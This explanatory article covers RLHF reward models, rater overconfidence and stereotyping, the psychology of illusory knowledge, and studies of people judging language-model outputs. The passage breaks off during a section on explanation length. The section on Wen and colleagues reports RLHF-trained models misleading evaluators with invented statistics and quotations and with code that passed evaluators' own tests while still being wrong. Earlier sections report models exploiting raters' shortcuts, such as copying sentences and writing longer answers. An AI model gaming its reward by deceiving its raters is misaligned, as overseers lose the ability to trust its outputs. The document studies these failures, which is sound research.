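# Rater overconfidence and stereotyping in human preference labels for reward models

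## How do human judgements train a reward model, and what can raters check?

A reward model scores the outputs of another AI system, and developers train it on people's choices. A rater (also called an annotator or labeller) reads two or more outputs for the same prompt and picks the one they think is better. The record of that choice is a preference label. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then train a language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, this way, and RLHF remains a standard step in turning a raw language model into an assistant.

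The method depends on raters being able to tell which output is better, and often they cannot. A rater who cannot tell may still feel sure of her choice, which makes her overconfident. She may also fall back on a stereotype, a belief about what members of a social group are like, and rate an output higher or lower because it fits or contradicts that belief. Social psychologists have studied whether people who wrongly feel informed about someone stereotype that person more. Whether raters do the same when they compare outputs is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on what developers ask them to do and what they can check.

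### From one choice to a trained model

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts. One of their example posts is short enough to follow a label from start to finish. In it, a 20-year-old man asks for tips for his first ever date, which is the next day. He and a girl he met at a festival will cycle to the beach. He adds that he had a girlfriend for three years, but they never went on actual dates.

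Suppose the rater sees this post with two summaries. Output 1 opens with "Going on my first ever date tomorrow". Output 2 opens with "First date after 3 years in a relationship", which could suggest that he has just come out of a long relationship, or that he is taking his girlfriend of three years to the beach. The rater notices the problem and picks output 1. The developers store the post, the two summaries and her choice, but not her reason.

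Next comes the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues started from a language model that could already summarise and added a final layer that outputs a single number, the reward. To connect rewards with choices they used a formula that goes back to the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons:

$$P(\text{output 1 preferred to output 2}) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two rewards and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The chance that a rater prefers output 1 depends only on the difference $r_1 - r_2$, so adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change it. The chance is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when output 1 leads by one point, and 95% when it leads by three. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the formula from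 a simpler idea, in which each item has a hidden positive strength and its probability of winning a comparison is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ gives the logistic form.

Training then adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices more probable. For each label, the loss is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. The loss is 0.13 if the chosen summary scores two points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower, which leads to a larger correction. Training on the label for the beach post therefore raises the reward of output 1 and lowers that of output 2. It also changes the rewards of other summaries with similar features, because the same parameters produce all the scores. A bias that many raters share enters the reward model in the same way.

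The reward gap measures how often raters prefer one output to the other. If 65 of 100 raters choose output 1, the best-fitting gap is about 0.62 points, whether those 65 were right or wrong. Lambert makes the related point that the "chosen" answer is often not correct, only the better of those on the screen.

OpenAI applied the procedure to a much wider range of tasks in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt, so one ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. The reward model's training data covered some 33,000 prompts. The last stage used another 31,000 prompts and no human labels. In that stage, the language model, which researchers call the policy, generates an output, the reward model scores it in place of a rater,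 and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward during this stage:

$$R = r - \beta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_0}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability of the output under the policy, $\pi_0$ its probability under the model from which training began, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, explained that the penalty keeps the policy from moving too far from the range of outputs where the reward model's scores are valid. It limits how far training can exploit a mistaken score, but it does not correct the score.

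Training has changed since these papers were published. Lambert describes RLHF as one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to, for example, a mathematics problem. Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the preference pairs. Others use AI systems for part of the rating, and outsiders do not know the proportion of human to AI labels in the latest models. Human judgements matter most where no program can determine which answer is better, but raters cannot determine this for many of those questions either.

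### What a few minutes allow

People rating answers from Google's Bard chatbot (since renamed Gemini) sometimes had as little as three minutes for each, according to a Bloomberg report described in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. Three invented cases give an idea of how much someone can verify in that time.

A user who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure asks whether she can use ibuprofen for back pain. According to one answer, an occasional dose is usually fine, but regular use can raise blood pressure and harm the kidneys. The other answer is longer and warmer, and gives the same advice without the kidney warning. A rater without medical training can see that both answers address the question and that neither contradicts itself, and a quick search will confirm that the two drugs interact. But she probably won't learn that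 the danger to the kidneys grows if the user also takes a diuretic, which neither answer mentions. Even a careful rater could miss this, because she would have to know already that diuretics are worth asking about.

Raters can miss errors in code. For example, a user wants a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and the model writes one that sorts the list and returns the element in the middle position. The rater tries it on 3, 1 and 2 and gets 2, which is correct. On 1, 2, 3 and 4, however, the function returns 3, when the median is 2.5. A programmer would try an even-length list at once, but a rater who does not program sees only tidy code and a test that worked. Current models rarely make mistakes this simple, but in a program of several hundred lines, even a programmer cannot find a rare failing input or a security hole in three minutes.

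The third case is a one-page summary of a 60-page report. A rater can use a text search to check within seconds whether a figure in the summary appears in the report. But only someone who has read the report can tell whether the summary omits the condition on which the main finding depends. A report of that length may run to 25,000 words, which takes about 100 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, whereas the rater of the beach post could keep the whole source in mind. Stiennon and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the facts their kind of model made up were fairly low-risk and easy to spot, but they expected mistakes to become subtler as systems grew more capable.

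When a full check takes too much effort, raters may use an easier one. Ziegler and colleagues told their raters to penalise inaccurate summaries but gave no instruction to penalise copying. The trained models became "smart copiers" that lifted whole sentences from the source, and raters preferred their summaries even to ones people had written. The researchers suspected that some raters were looking for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. This is a reasonable test, since copied sentences are seldom false, but copying has little to do with whether a summary is good.

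High agreement among raters does not rule this out, because two raters who both look for copied sentences will also agree. In that project, researchers choosing among four summaries of a Reddit post agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with the hired raters only 46% of the time. Guessing would give 25%. Stiennon and colleagues then trained their raters closely and reached 77% agreement between raters and researchers on two-way choices, while the InstructGPT raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. These rates are respectable for a subjective task.

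### Why a direct answer may be wrong

Before most of this work existed, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gave four reasons why people may answer wrongly when simply asked which of two things is better. The paper argues for doing experiments but does not report any, so its reasons are best read as possible problems to investigate.

People have cognitive biases and ethical ones, such as favouring their own group, and their quick answers mostly reflect fast intuitive judgement. OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), a short companion post, adds that how wrong people judge an action to be can depend on whether the question includes the word "morally". People also lack domain knowledge. Deciding whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice may take detailed knowledge of both medicine and law, and some questions need expertise in more fields than any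 one person has. People's cognitive capacity is limited too. Someone designing the best transit system for a city might understand every part and still be unable to work through the whole.

The remaining reason is that the correct answer sometimes depends on the community. In a trust game, one player, the investor, hands money to another, the trustee, who decides how much to give back. The right amount to return may be at least half in one community and something else in another. Irving and Askell point out that asking earlier players how much a trustee *should* return could reveal the local norm, while asking how much most trustees *do* return would not.

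These problems need different remedies. More time helps a rater who is short of capacity, but it does much less for the rater with the ibuprofen question, who needs a pharmacist. Neither time nor expertise will reveal a local norm if the developers have recruited raters from the wrong place or worded the question badly.

Irving and Askell argue that such cases still have a right answer, which is the one the person would give if they had their biases pointed out, all the relevant knowledge and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium, though Irving and Askell concede that it may not be well defined for real people. They also warn that advanced systems may produce answers that sound plausible but are wrong in non-obvious ways. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training on human choices may supply no standard of truth beyond which answers people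 call best. The UK AI Security Institute has since put human error on its research agenda. In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), an interview study with 17 experts, several argued that computational methods struggle to capture what harm means to people in practice.

### Confidence, calibration and the Brier score

A rater who knows that she lacks the expertise to judge an answer can look the matter up or pass the prompt to someone else. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* recounts a December 2024 TechCrunch report that the guidelines for contractors rating Gemini's answers had changed. Earlier guidelines told them to skip prompts for which they lacked critical expertise, such as in coding or mathematics, while the new ones told them to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. Google replied that raters also judge style and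 format, and that the ratings do not directly affect its algorithms, so the report is not evidence about reward-model training in particular. But both rules depend on raters knowing which parts they understand.

Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches the share of her judgements that are correct. A rater who states 90% confidence in each of 100 judgements is well calibrated if 90 are correct, but overconfident by 25 percentage points if only 65 are.

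The Brier score puts a price on such errors. For each judgement, take the stated probability of being right, subtract it from the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and square the difference; the score is the average, and lower is better. Each of her 65 correct judgements costs $(1 - 0.9)^2 = 0.01$ and each of the 35 wrong ones costs $(0 - 0.9)^2 = 0.81$:

$$\frac{65 \times 0.01 + 35 \times 0.81}{100} = 0.29$$

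A rater who states 50% confidence every time scores 0.25. Our rater picks the right output clearly more often than chance, yet her stated confidence scores worse than that. If she had made the same choices but stated 65% each time, she would have scored about 0.23. A rater can also be perfectly calibrated and still give useless labels, by guessing at random and always stating 50%.

An ordinary preference label does not record how confident the rater was. Some interfaces offer a scale, and Lambert describes one with eight steps that run from a strong preference for one output to a strong preference for the other. But strength of preference is not the same as confidence of being right, and developers commonly reduce the scale to a win or loss before training. Overconfidence does its harm before the rater chooses a label, when she feels sure and skips the search that would have changed her mind.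 Measuring overconfidence requires tasks with known answers, and Ziegler and colleagues noted that their comparisons had no unambiguous ground truth.

### Stereotypes and surface cues

A rater who cannot check the substance of an output has to react to something else, such as the people it describes or its supposed author. Suppose she compares two equally well-written stories, one about a male surgeon and the other about a female surgeon. She might find the first more natural because she thinks of surgeons as men. She might also trust advice on engine repair less if she believes a woman wrote it than if she believes a man did. An AI system can trigger this reaction too if its developers have given it a name or a way of speaking that suggests a social group.

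A rater may also take a surface cue, such as length, fluency or a confident tone, as a sign of quality. Stiennon and colleagues found that their models had learned to write longer summaries, and when they controlled for length, raters' preference for the models' summaries over the human-written ones fell by about five percentage points. Lambert's list of known biases in preference data includes wordiness, formatting and the undue influence of an answer's opening words.

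Only the reactions to the people described and to the supposed author are stereotyping in the sense used here, because only they apply a belief about a social group to an individual. A preference for long answers may damage a reward model just as much, but it involves no belief about a group, so evidence of it is not evidence of stereotyping. Stereotyping can be hard to identify in practice. A rater who marks down an answer in a regional dialect may find it less fluent or may think less of the people who speak that way, and the label is the same in both cases. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to keep the text fixed and change only what raters believe about its author.

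## Why do people feel they know enough to judge when they do not?

People can't directly measure how much they know, so they estimate it from signs such as how easily an answer comes to mind, how much they have read, or how good they think they are at the subject. All of these can increase without any improvement in accuracy. The evidence in this section comes from psychology experiments, mostly with American students and online participants who judged strangers, predicted ball games or rated their own knowledge. None of the participants labelled AI outputs, so the experiments show how a rater might come to feel sure, but not how often this happens.

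### A fuller picture of a person

Gill, Swann and Silvera (1998) argued in *On the Genesis of Confidence* that people are confident in their impression of someone when their mental picture of that person is rich, meaning it contains a fairly large amount of information and its parts fit together. A rich picture makes judgements quick and subjectively easy, and this fluency makes people confident.

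In the first of their five experiments, 87 psychology students at the University of Texas watched a videotaped interview with a stranger of the opposite sex. They then predicted how the stranger had answered a questionnaire about sexual history and rated his or her own intellect, social skills, artistic ability, athletic ability and looks. Some students knew beforehand which traits they would have to predict, while others were told only to form an impression. Some heard the stranger agree or disagree with 15 statements about everyday behaviour and attitudes, while others watched the same footage with the sound off.

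The students who knew the traits and heard the 15 responses were more confident than the rest, but their predictions were no more accurate. Two other groups said what they thought the stranger was really like instead of predicting the stranger's answers. Confidence averaged 70% in the group that heard the responses and 51% in the group that did not, again with no detectable difference in accuracy.

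The main comparison included about 43 students, so it could easily have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy. Gill and colleagues pointed out, though, that their measure was sensitive enough to pick up differences between men and women.

To see whether fluency was responsible, the researchers timed 101 male students making the same kind of predictions about one woman. Students with the rich picture took an average of 6.6 seconds to predict each of her self-ratings, compared with 7.6 seconds for the others. When the researchers statistically controlled for fluency, the rich picture was no longer associated with higher confidence. Students with the rich picture were more accurate than the others about the woman's self-ratings but less accurate about her sexual history.

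Another experiment raised fluency without adding any information about the person. Students spent five minutes defining either "ambition" or "intelligence" in what they took to be an unrelated study, then watched the same three-minute tape of a man. They were more confident judging him on the trait they had defined than on the other trait.

Only some kinds of information raise confidence. Gill and colleagues asked 116 students to rate "Lisa", an 18-year-old who had not yet chosen a major, on kindness, intelligence and three other traits, and to say how confident they were. Most then spent 30 seconds reading six more facts about her before rating her again. Irrelevant facts, such as her living within walking distance of the campus, made no difference, but relevant facts, such as her having volunteered to build houses for disadvantaged people, raised confidence about her kindness from 2.1 to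 5.0 on a nine-point scale.

But confidence also rose, from 2.3 to 3.6, after pseudorelevant facts, which seem to bear on a trait but have no implication for it. One such fact was that Lisa liked renting old films and mysteries with her friends. Seven graduate students had judged beforehand that these facts were not evidence for or against kindness or intelligence. Participants held opinions of Lisa that were about as moderate as before, but felt surer of them. An AI answer can contain a lot of material like this. If the longer answer to the ibuprofen question also discussed posture and the common causes of back pain, a rater would have more to think about but still wouldn't know whether the drug was safe.

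People can feel informed even when they have received no information. In the last experiment, 37 male students listened to a tape and then made predictions about a young woman. Those who heard readings from Kahlil Gibran's *The Prophet* were 38% confident on average. A second group heard the same book with unintelligible voices in the background, and the experimenter told them that the tape contained a subliminal interview with her, a sham taken from earlier research on stereotyping. They averaged 51%. Students who heard a real interview averaged 70%, though they rated their tape no more helpful than the sham group rated theirs. Believing that one has information and actually having it thus seem to raise confidence separately, although with only about a dozen men per group, the size of each effect is uncertain.

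### Facts that crowd out better evidence

In the experiments on first impressions, extra information mostly left accuracy unchanged, but it can also reduce accuracy. In *The illusion of knowledge*, Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007) asked people to predict the results of games from a National Basketball Association season. Everyone saw the teams' win records and the halftime score, and half of the participants also learned the teams' names. Knowing the names made basketball fans more confident but less accurate, even though they believed it improved their predictions.

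Participants who knew the team names gave less weight to the win records and halftime scores, partly because they liked to bet on familiar teams even when the statistics favoured the opponent. In the final experiment, fans bet real money, and those who knew the names earned less but still believed the names helped. A rater would do something similar if she saw one of two programs fail a test but chose it anyway because it used a library she recognised.

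People can be overconfident even without familiar names. The psychologist Art Markman describes a 2008 paper by Claire Tsai, Joshua Klayman and Reid Hastie, who asked college football experts to predict games from information about the teams, without the schools' names. They found that more information made people more confident even when it did not make them more accurate. So having more information was probably enough to raise the fans' confidence, but their accuracy fell because the names drew their attention away from better evidence.

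### Thinking of oneself as an expert

People may also feel able to judge because they have a high opinion of themselves, regardless of what they know about the case. Psychologists study this through overclaiming, in which people say they know things that do not exist.

Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, found that people who thought they knew a lot about finance claimed more knowledge of invented financial terms, regardless of how much they actually knew. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, 100 participants rated their general knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of 15 terms. Twelve were real, such as "inflation" and "home equity". The researchers had made up the other three, "pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit".

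To test whether the self-declared experts were only showing off, the researchers warned some participants in another experiment that the list would include fake terms. Scientific American's *You Don't Know as Much as You Think* reports that the warning made people claim less overall, but those who rated their own knowledge highly still claimed more than the others. This suggests that they did find the terms familiar.

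The researchers then used a geography quiz to test whether feeling knowledgeable causes people to claim knowledge they don't have. They randomly assigned participants to an easy quiz about iconic US cities, a difficult quiz about obscure places, or no quiz. People who took the easy quiz rated their knowledge of US geography higher than the other groups rated theirs. Everyone then rated their familiarity with a list of American places. All three groups recognised real ones such as Philadelphia, but the easy-quiz group claimed more knowledge of places the researchers had invented, such as Cashmere, Oregon. The quiz had taught them nothing about these invented places and had only raised their opinion of their own knowledge.

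People who believe they know a subject can falsely remember invented terms from it. Fradera (2015), in *Experts are especially prone to claiming they know more than they do*, describes the researchers' idea that this comes from a "feeling of knowing". Someone who has studied biology has words like "metabolic" in memory, so the invented "meta-toxin" sounds vaguely familiar. Because she believes she knows biology, she takes that familiarity for knowledge.

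In *When do people claim to know the unknowable?* (2025), Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning found that participants claimed more knowledge of invented finance terms, such as "reversed index", when the other terms in the list were well known ("bond", "debt") than when they were lesser known ("hurdle rate", "realized volatility"). Their explanation is that people recognise the real terms, conclude that they know about finance, and infer that they must know the invented terms too. Raters might similarly feel they know a false technical claim in an AI answer when the sentences around it are familiar and true.

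Training can make people more likely to claim knowledge they don't have. *Learning More Than You Can Know* (Atir and Dunning, 2025) followed students through a semester of introductory finance. The students' claims to know made-up terms rose by 56%, compared with 8% for students taking a class on another subject, according to a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS (2025). In a similar comparison with a class on psychology and law, overclaiming was still elevated two years later.

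These students had chosen their own courses, but Atir and Dunning found the same effect when they randomly assigned people to a short lesson on GPS or on another topic. The GPS group claimed to know more invented GPS terms. It was also more confident about real GPS material that the lesson had not covered, even after the researchers controlled for scores on a test of that material. The lesson seems to have made participants feel more expert and taught them enough of the basics to guess plausibly, but wrongly, what an unknown term meant. A company that gives its raters a short introduction to medicine before they compare medical answers could make them overconfident in the same way, although Atir and Dunning did not study raters.

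### Half of the arguments

People who have read something relevant and true may still be missing the part that would change their minds. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) ran an experiment on this with 1,261 Americans recruited online. Each participant read an article about a school that was running out of water and had to decide whether to merge with another.

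The control group read an article with three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral fact. Other participants read the neutral fact and the arguments for only one side. In the control group, 55% recommended a merger, compared with about 88% of those who read only the arguments for merging and about 23% of those who read only the arguments for staying separate.

People given half of the arguments rated the adequacy of their information and their competence to decide as highly as the control group did. They were also more confident that their recommendation was the best one (71 versus 65 on a 100-point scale).

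That last result seems to contradict the finding that more information makes people more confident. Angus Fletcher, one of the researchers, told Popular Science in *Why people insist they're correct without all the facts* that "the less that our brain knows, the more confident it is". His claim goes further than the experiment supports, because the participants with fewer arguments also saw only one side. Gill and colleagues' account suggests a simpler explanation, that confidence depends on how well the information fits together as well as how much there is, and four pieces that agree may fit together better than seven that conflict.

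The adequacy ratings also have a weakness. They combined five questions, which covered whether there was enough information but also whether it was relevant, believable, important and trustworthy. Someone who has read half of the arguments can correctly call them relevant and believable. A separate question asked whether participants understood enough of the key details to make a good decision, and every group's average was around two-thirds of the scale. All groups also reported having some questions left.

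Gehlbach and colleagues concede that participants had no way of knowing that anything was missing, but reply that people are often in the same situation in ordinary life. The rater with the ibuprofen question is in that situation too, since neither answer mentions diuretics. Comparing two answers can show a rater that something is missing only if one of them includes it.

### Explanations and web searches

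People believe they understand complex things in more detail than they do, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Most people would say they know how a zipper or a flush toilet works until they have to write down the steps. The illusion is much stronger for explanations than for facts, procedures or stories, and strongest for devices whose working parts are visible. People notice at once when they can't recall a country's capital, but someone who has seen a zipper close thousands of times can easily mistake seeing it work for understanding how it works. Trying to explain the mechanism shows people what they don't know, so some researchers have proposed explanation as a remedy.

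Pictures can also make people feel they know more than they do. According to *Uninformative photos can increase people's perceived knowledge of complicated processes*, a photo may help related thoughts and images come to mind more easily, and people sometimes conclude from this ease that they know the process.

Web searches also inflate confidence. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015), in *Searching for Explanations*, reported nine experiments in which some participants looked up explanations online and others did not. Those who had searched then gave higher estimates of their ability to explain things, including things they had not looked up. They also expected their brains to be more active while they answered unrelated questions. The difference remained when the researchers matched the groups for time spent and content seen, and it appeared even when a search turned up nothing useful. Further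 experiments indicated that general overconfidence was not the cause.

In NPR's *Searching Online May Make You Think You're Smarter Than You Are* (2015), Fisher suggests that people overestimate their knowledge because searching is so easy. Someone who has to ask a friend for help must notice that she doesn't know the answer, whereas a search engine supplies it before she has time to notice.

*Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) independently replicated the effect across four experiments. Participants rated their ability to explain things more highly after searching for explanations than after reading the same explanations without a search, so the content alone cannot account for the difference.

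Raters should still look things up. These experiments measured only how well people thought they could explain something, and a search can correct a wrong label even if it also makes the rater overestimate her knowledge. That overestimate is more likely to cause harm in the next task, where a rater who has looked up one drug interaction may feel that she understands drug interactions in general and judge the answer from memory.

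### When more information does help

In nearly all of these cases, people seem to have judged their knowledge by how easily something came to mind, or by how much material they had and how well it fitted together. But not all of the experiments demonstrate overconfidence in the strict sense. Hall and colleagues could check each prediction against the result of a game, and Gill and colleagues could check theirs against a stranger's actual answers. Anyone who claims to know an invented term must be wrong. The school merger had no correct answer, so that experiment can show that people felt well informed when they had only half of the arguments, but not that they chose badly.

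The confidence also has different sources. Lisa's taste in films was at least information about Lisa, while the easy geography quiz changed only what people thought of themselves. It is unclear how far feeling knowledgeable about one subject affects confidence in others. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning found in 2015 that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about biology overclaimed in biology specifically. In *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert (economist) opinion*, however, Meyers, Turpin and colleagues found that undermining people's sense of what they knew made them listen more to economists, even if the knowledge in question had nothing to do with the economic issue.

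More information sometimes also improves judgement. In the experiment with the tapes, the average correlation between students' predictions and the woman's self-ratings was 0.59 for those who heard the real interview and 0.10 for those who heard the sham one, although a second measure of accuracy showed no difference. Some of Gehlbach and colleagues' participants later read the arguments they had missed. About a third of them changed their recommendation, after which the group favoured a merger about as often as the control group did, and average confidence fell from 71 to 67. These participants had only just formed their opinions, which were about a fictional school, and people may be harder to persuade on questions they already care about.

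Real expertise also helps, though only modestly. Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024), in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, pooled 17 of their own studies and found that people who knew more about a subject were less likely to claim knowledge of invented terms in it. Expertise helped most among people who saw themselves as experts, who are otherwise the most likely to overclaim. Knowledgeable people also judged more automatically whether they knew a term, while less knowledgeable people were more likely to deliberate. The researchers suspect that deliberating gave some of them a false sense of familiarity. If so, giving raters more time without more knowledge could occasionally make them more confident about something they don't know.

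According to *Bayesian Overconfidence*, researchers typically find that people overestimate their performance on difficult tasks and underestimate it on easy ones. If raters follow this pattern, the same person could be overconfident when judging a program of several hundred lines and underconfident when judging a summary of a short Reddit post.

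## How well does raters' confidence match their accuracy on AI outputs?

Researchers have tested how well people judge AI outputs by showing them answers, arguments and programs written by language models and comparing their judgements with the truth. These studies measured different things that are easy to confuse.

Accuracy is the share of outputs a rater judges correctly, and the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs she accepts as right. Both differ from her stated confidence. Suppose a rater reads 100 answers, of which 80 are correct, and accepts all of them. Her accuracy is 80%, but her false acceptance rate is 100%. If she also says each time that she is 80% sure, she is perfectly calibrated. A high false acceptance rate therefore doesn't prove overconfidence. Measuring overconfidence requires data on both confidence and accuracy.

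### Judging against the clock

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. They hired people to judge a model's outputs from before and after this training.

In the reading comprehension task, each question had two possible answers and was about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take about 15 minutes to read. The model chose an answer and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage on the screen. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The researchers had started with 45 people for the reading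 task and 20 for the programming task, and dropped those who were careless, cheated or blindly agreed with the model.

Nobody knew which version of the model had produced an output, and nobody saw the same question twice. The evaluators did worse after RLHF in all three set-ups:

| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong judgements, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
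|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model built for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, with a reward model built from general chat preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, with a reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, evaluators accepted incorrect outputs more often, by 24.1 percentage points in the first reading set-up and 18.3 points in programming. They approved outputs overall 6 to 14 points more often than before training, although the outputs were barely more correct.

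The researchers counted "unsure" as a rejection of the model's answer, so some of the errors in the 58.5% error rate came from people who admitted that they didn't know. The rate therefore can't be compared directly with the 50% expected from guessing between two options. This rule cannot have inflated false acceptance, because "unsure" never counted as acceptance.

The evaluators still made an effort after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on reading questions, as they had before, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (an average of 558 seconds, compared with 540). Their checks failed because the outputs had changed. In the reading task, the trained models supported wrong answers with invented statistics and quotations that evaluators found convincing, and contradicted themselves less often than the model did before RLHF.

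In programming, many of the trained model's wrong programs passed every test the evaluator wrote, as the faulty median function passed the rater's only test. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of tests for its problem. The untrained model's program for the same problem was also wrong, but it passed 58% of the tests, its structure was tidier, and its mistake was easy to find.

### Did ordinary training cause this?

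In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code behind these experiments and argued that major bugs may account for much of the result.

In the reading task, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. It could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check whether the answer was correct. The model in training received only the beginning of the passage, which in almost nine out of ten cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. Under these conditions, it could learn to be persuasive much more easily than it could learn to be correct. The problem was milder in the programming task, where the experiment's code cut off around a third of the problem descriptions and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code that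 people find hard to read.

Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three set-ups, the reading task with the general reward model. Using the original code, they reproduced the original result that reward rose during training but accuracy did not. They then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

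The critics also cut the passages again while keeping the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as reward rose. So the missing text seems to explain why the model failed to improve, while the switch to Llama 3.1 or the new prompts must explain why it no longer got worse. The critics did not test those two changes separately. They also did not repeat the human evaluation, or rerun the programming task or the reading task with the other reward model.

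The critics accept that training a model on human approval gives it an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. They doubt that these experiments show how often or how strongly it happens when developers train on hired raters' judgements.

In a reply that the critics published with their analysis, the original researchers say they withheld the passage on purpose, to imitate a person with no time to check a long source. They also point out that truncating texts is common in reinforcement learning, and that they never prompted the model to deceive the evaluators or rewarded it for doing so. The critics note that the original paper does not mention the missing text. The reply is only partly convincing, because a person with three minutes can still search the passage for the relevant sentence, which the reward model could not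 do. The 24-point increase is therefore a poor guide to the effect of ordinary RLHF.

But the dispute is about how the models became persuasive, not whether the evaluators made mistakes. Even before RLHF, evaluators with the whole passage in front of them accepted 41% to 47% of the wrong reading answers, and evaluators accepted 30% of the wrong programs. These figures are more useful for judging what raters can do in a few minutes, because they don't depend on the disputed training.

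### How sure people say they are

Wen and colleagues also asked the evaluators to rate their confidence as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. After the model was trained with RLHF, evaluators in the reading task were more often 100% confident that a wrong answer was right. In the programming task, the increase was mainly at 75%. The researchers suspect that the students knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs.

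The study's payment scheme makes these figures hard to interpret. In the programming task, a correct judgement earned $9 at 100% confidence and $4 at 75%. An incorrect one earned $1 at 100% and $2 at 75%, and "unsure" always earned $2. A student who had no idea whether a program worked could therefore expect to earn $5 on average by claiming to be certain, $3 by claiming 75% confidence and only $2 by answering "unsure". In the reading task, the bonus did not depend on confidence. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage people from answering 50%, and they warn readers not to treat the confidence levels as true probabilities. With a bonus based on the Brier score, people would have earned the most on average by reporting their true confidence.

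The clearest measurements of confidence come from people acting as chatbot users. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, recruited 301 Americans online, showed each one 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. Some saw multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o.

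To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the estimates into bins by confidence and compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were correct. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of estimates in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is a bin, $|B_m|$ is the number of estimates in it and $N$ is the total number. The rater who stated 90% confidence and was right 65% of the time would have an error of 0.25. People's estimates had a much larger calibration error than the probabilities the models assigned internally to their own answers. On the multiple-choice questions, the error came mainly from overconfidence.

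The researchers also measured discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. The score is how often a randomly chosen correct answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing would give 50%. Participants scored about 59% or 60% with each of the three models, whereas the models' internal probabilities scored 75% to 78%.

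Discrimination matters more than calibration for preference labels, because overestimating every answer by the same 20 points doesn't change which one a rater ranks higher. A rater who discriminates as poorly as these participants would pick the wrong answer in about two pairs out of five. That estimate is rough because the participants saw one answer at a time, and seeing two contradictory answers might have made them more suspicious.

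Most participants lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. When they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, with the model's explanation in view, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

UC Irvine (2025), where the researchers work, reported in its announcement of the study that people generally overestimate the accuracy of language models. The experiments don't quite establish this, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were uncertain, so GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of its multiple-choice questions and PaLM 2 on 50%. Someone whose confidence in GPT-3.5 was accurate for ordinary questions would have looked overconfident on these, in line with the usual finding that people overestimate their performance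 on difficult tasks. But the selection doesn't explain why people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, since the models' internal probabilities separated the two fairly well on the same questions.

### Length

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third kind gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure".

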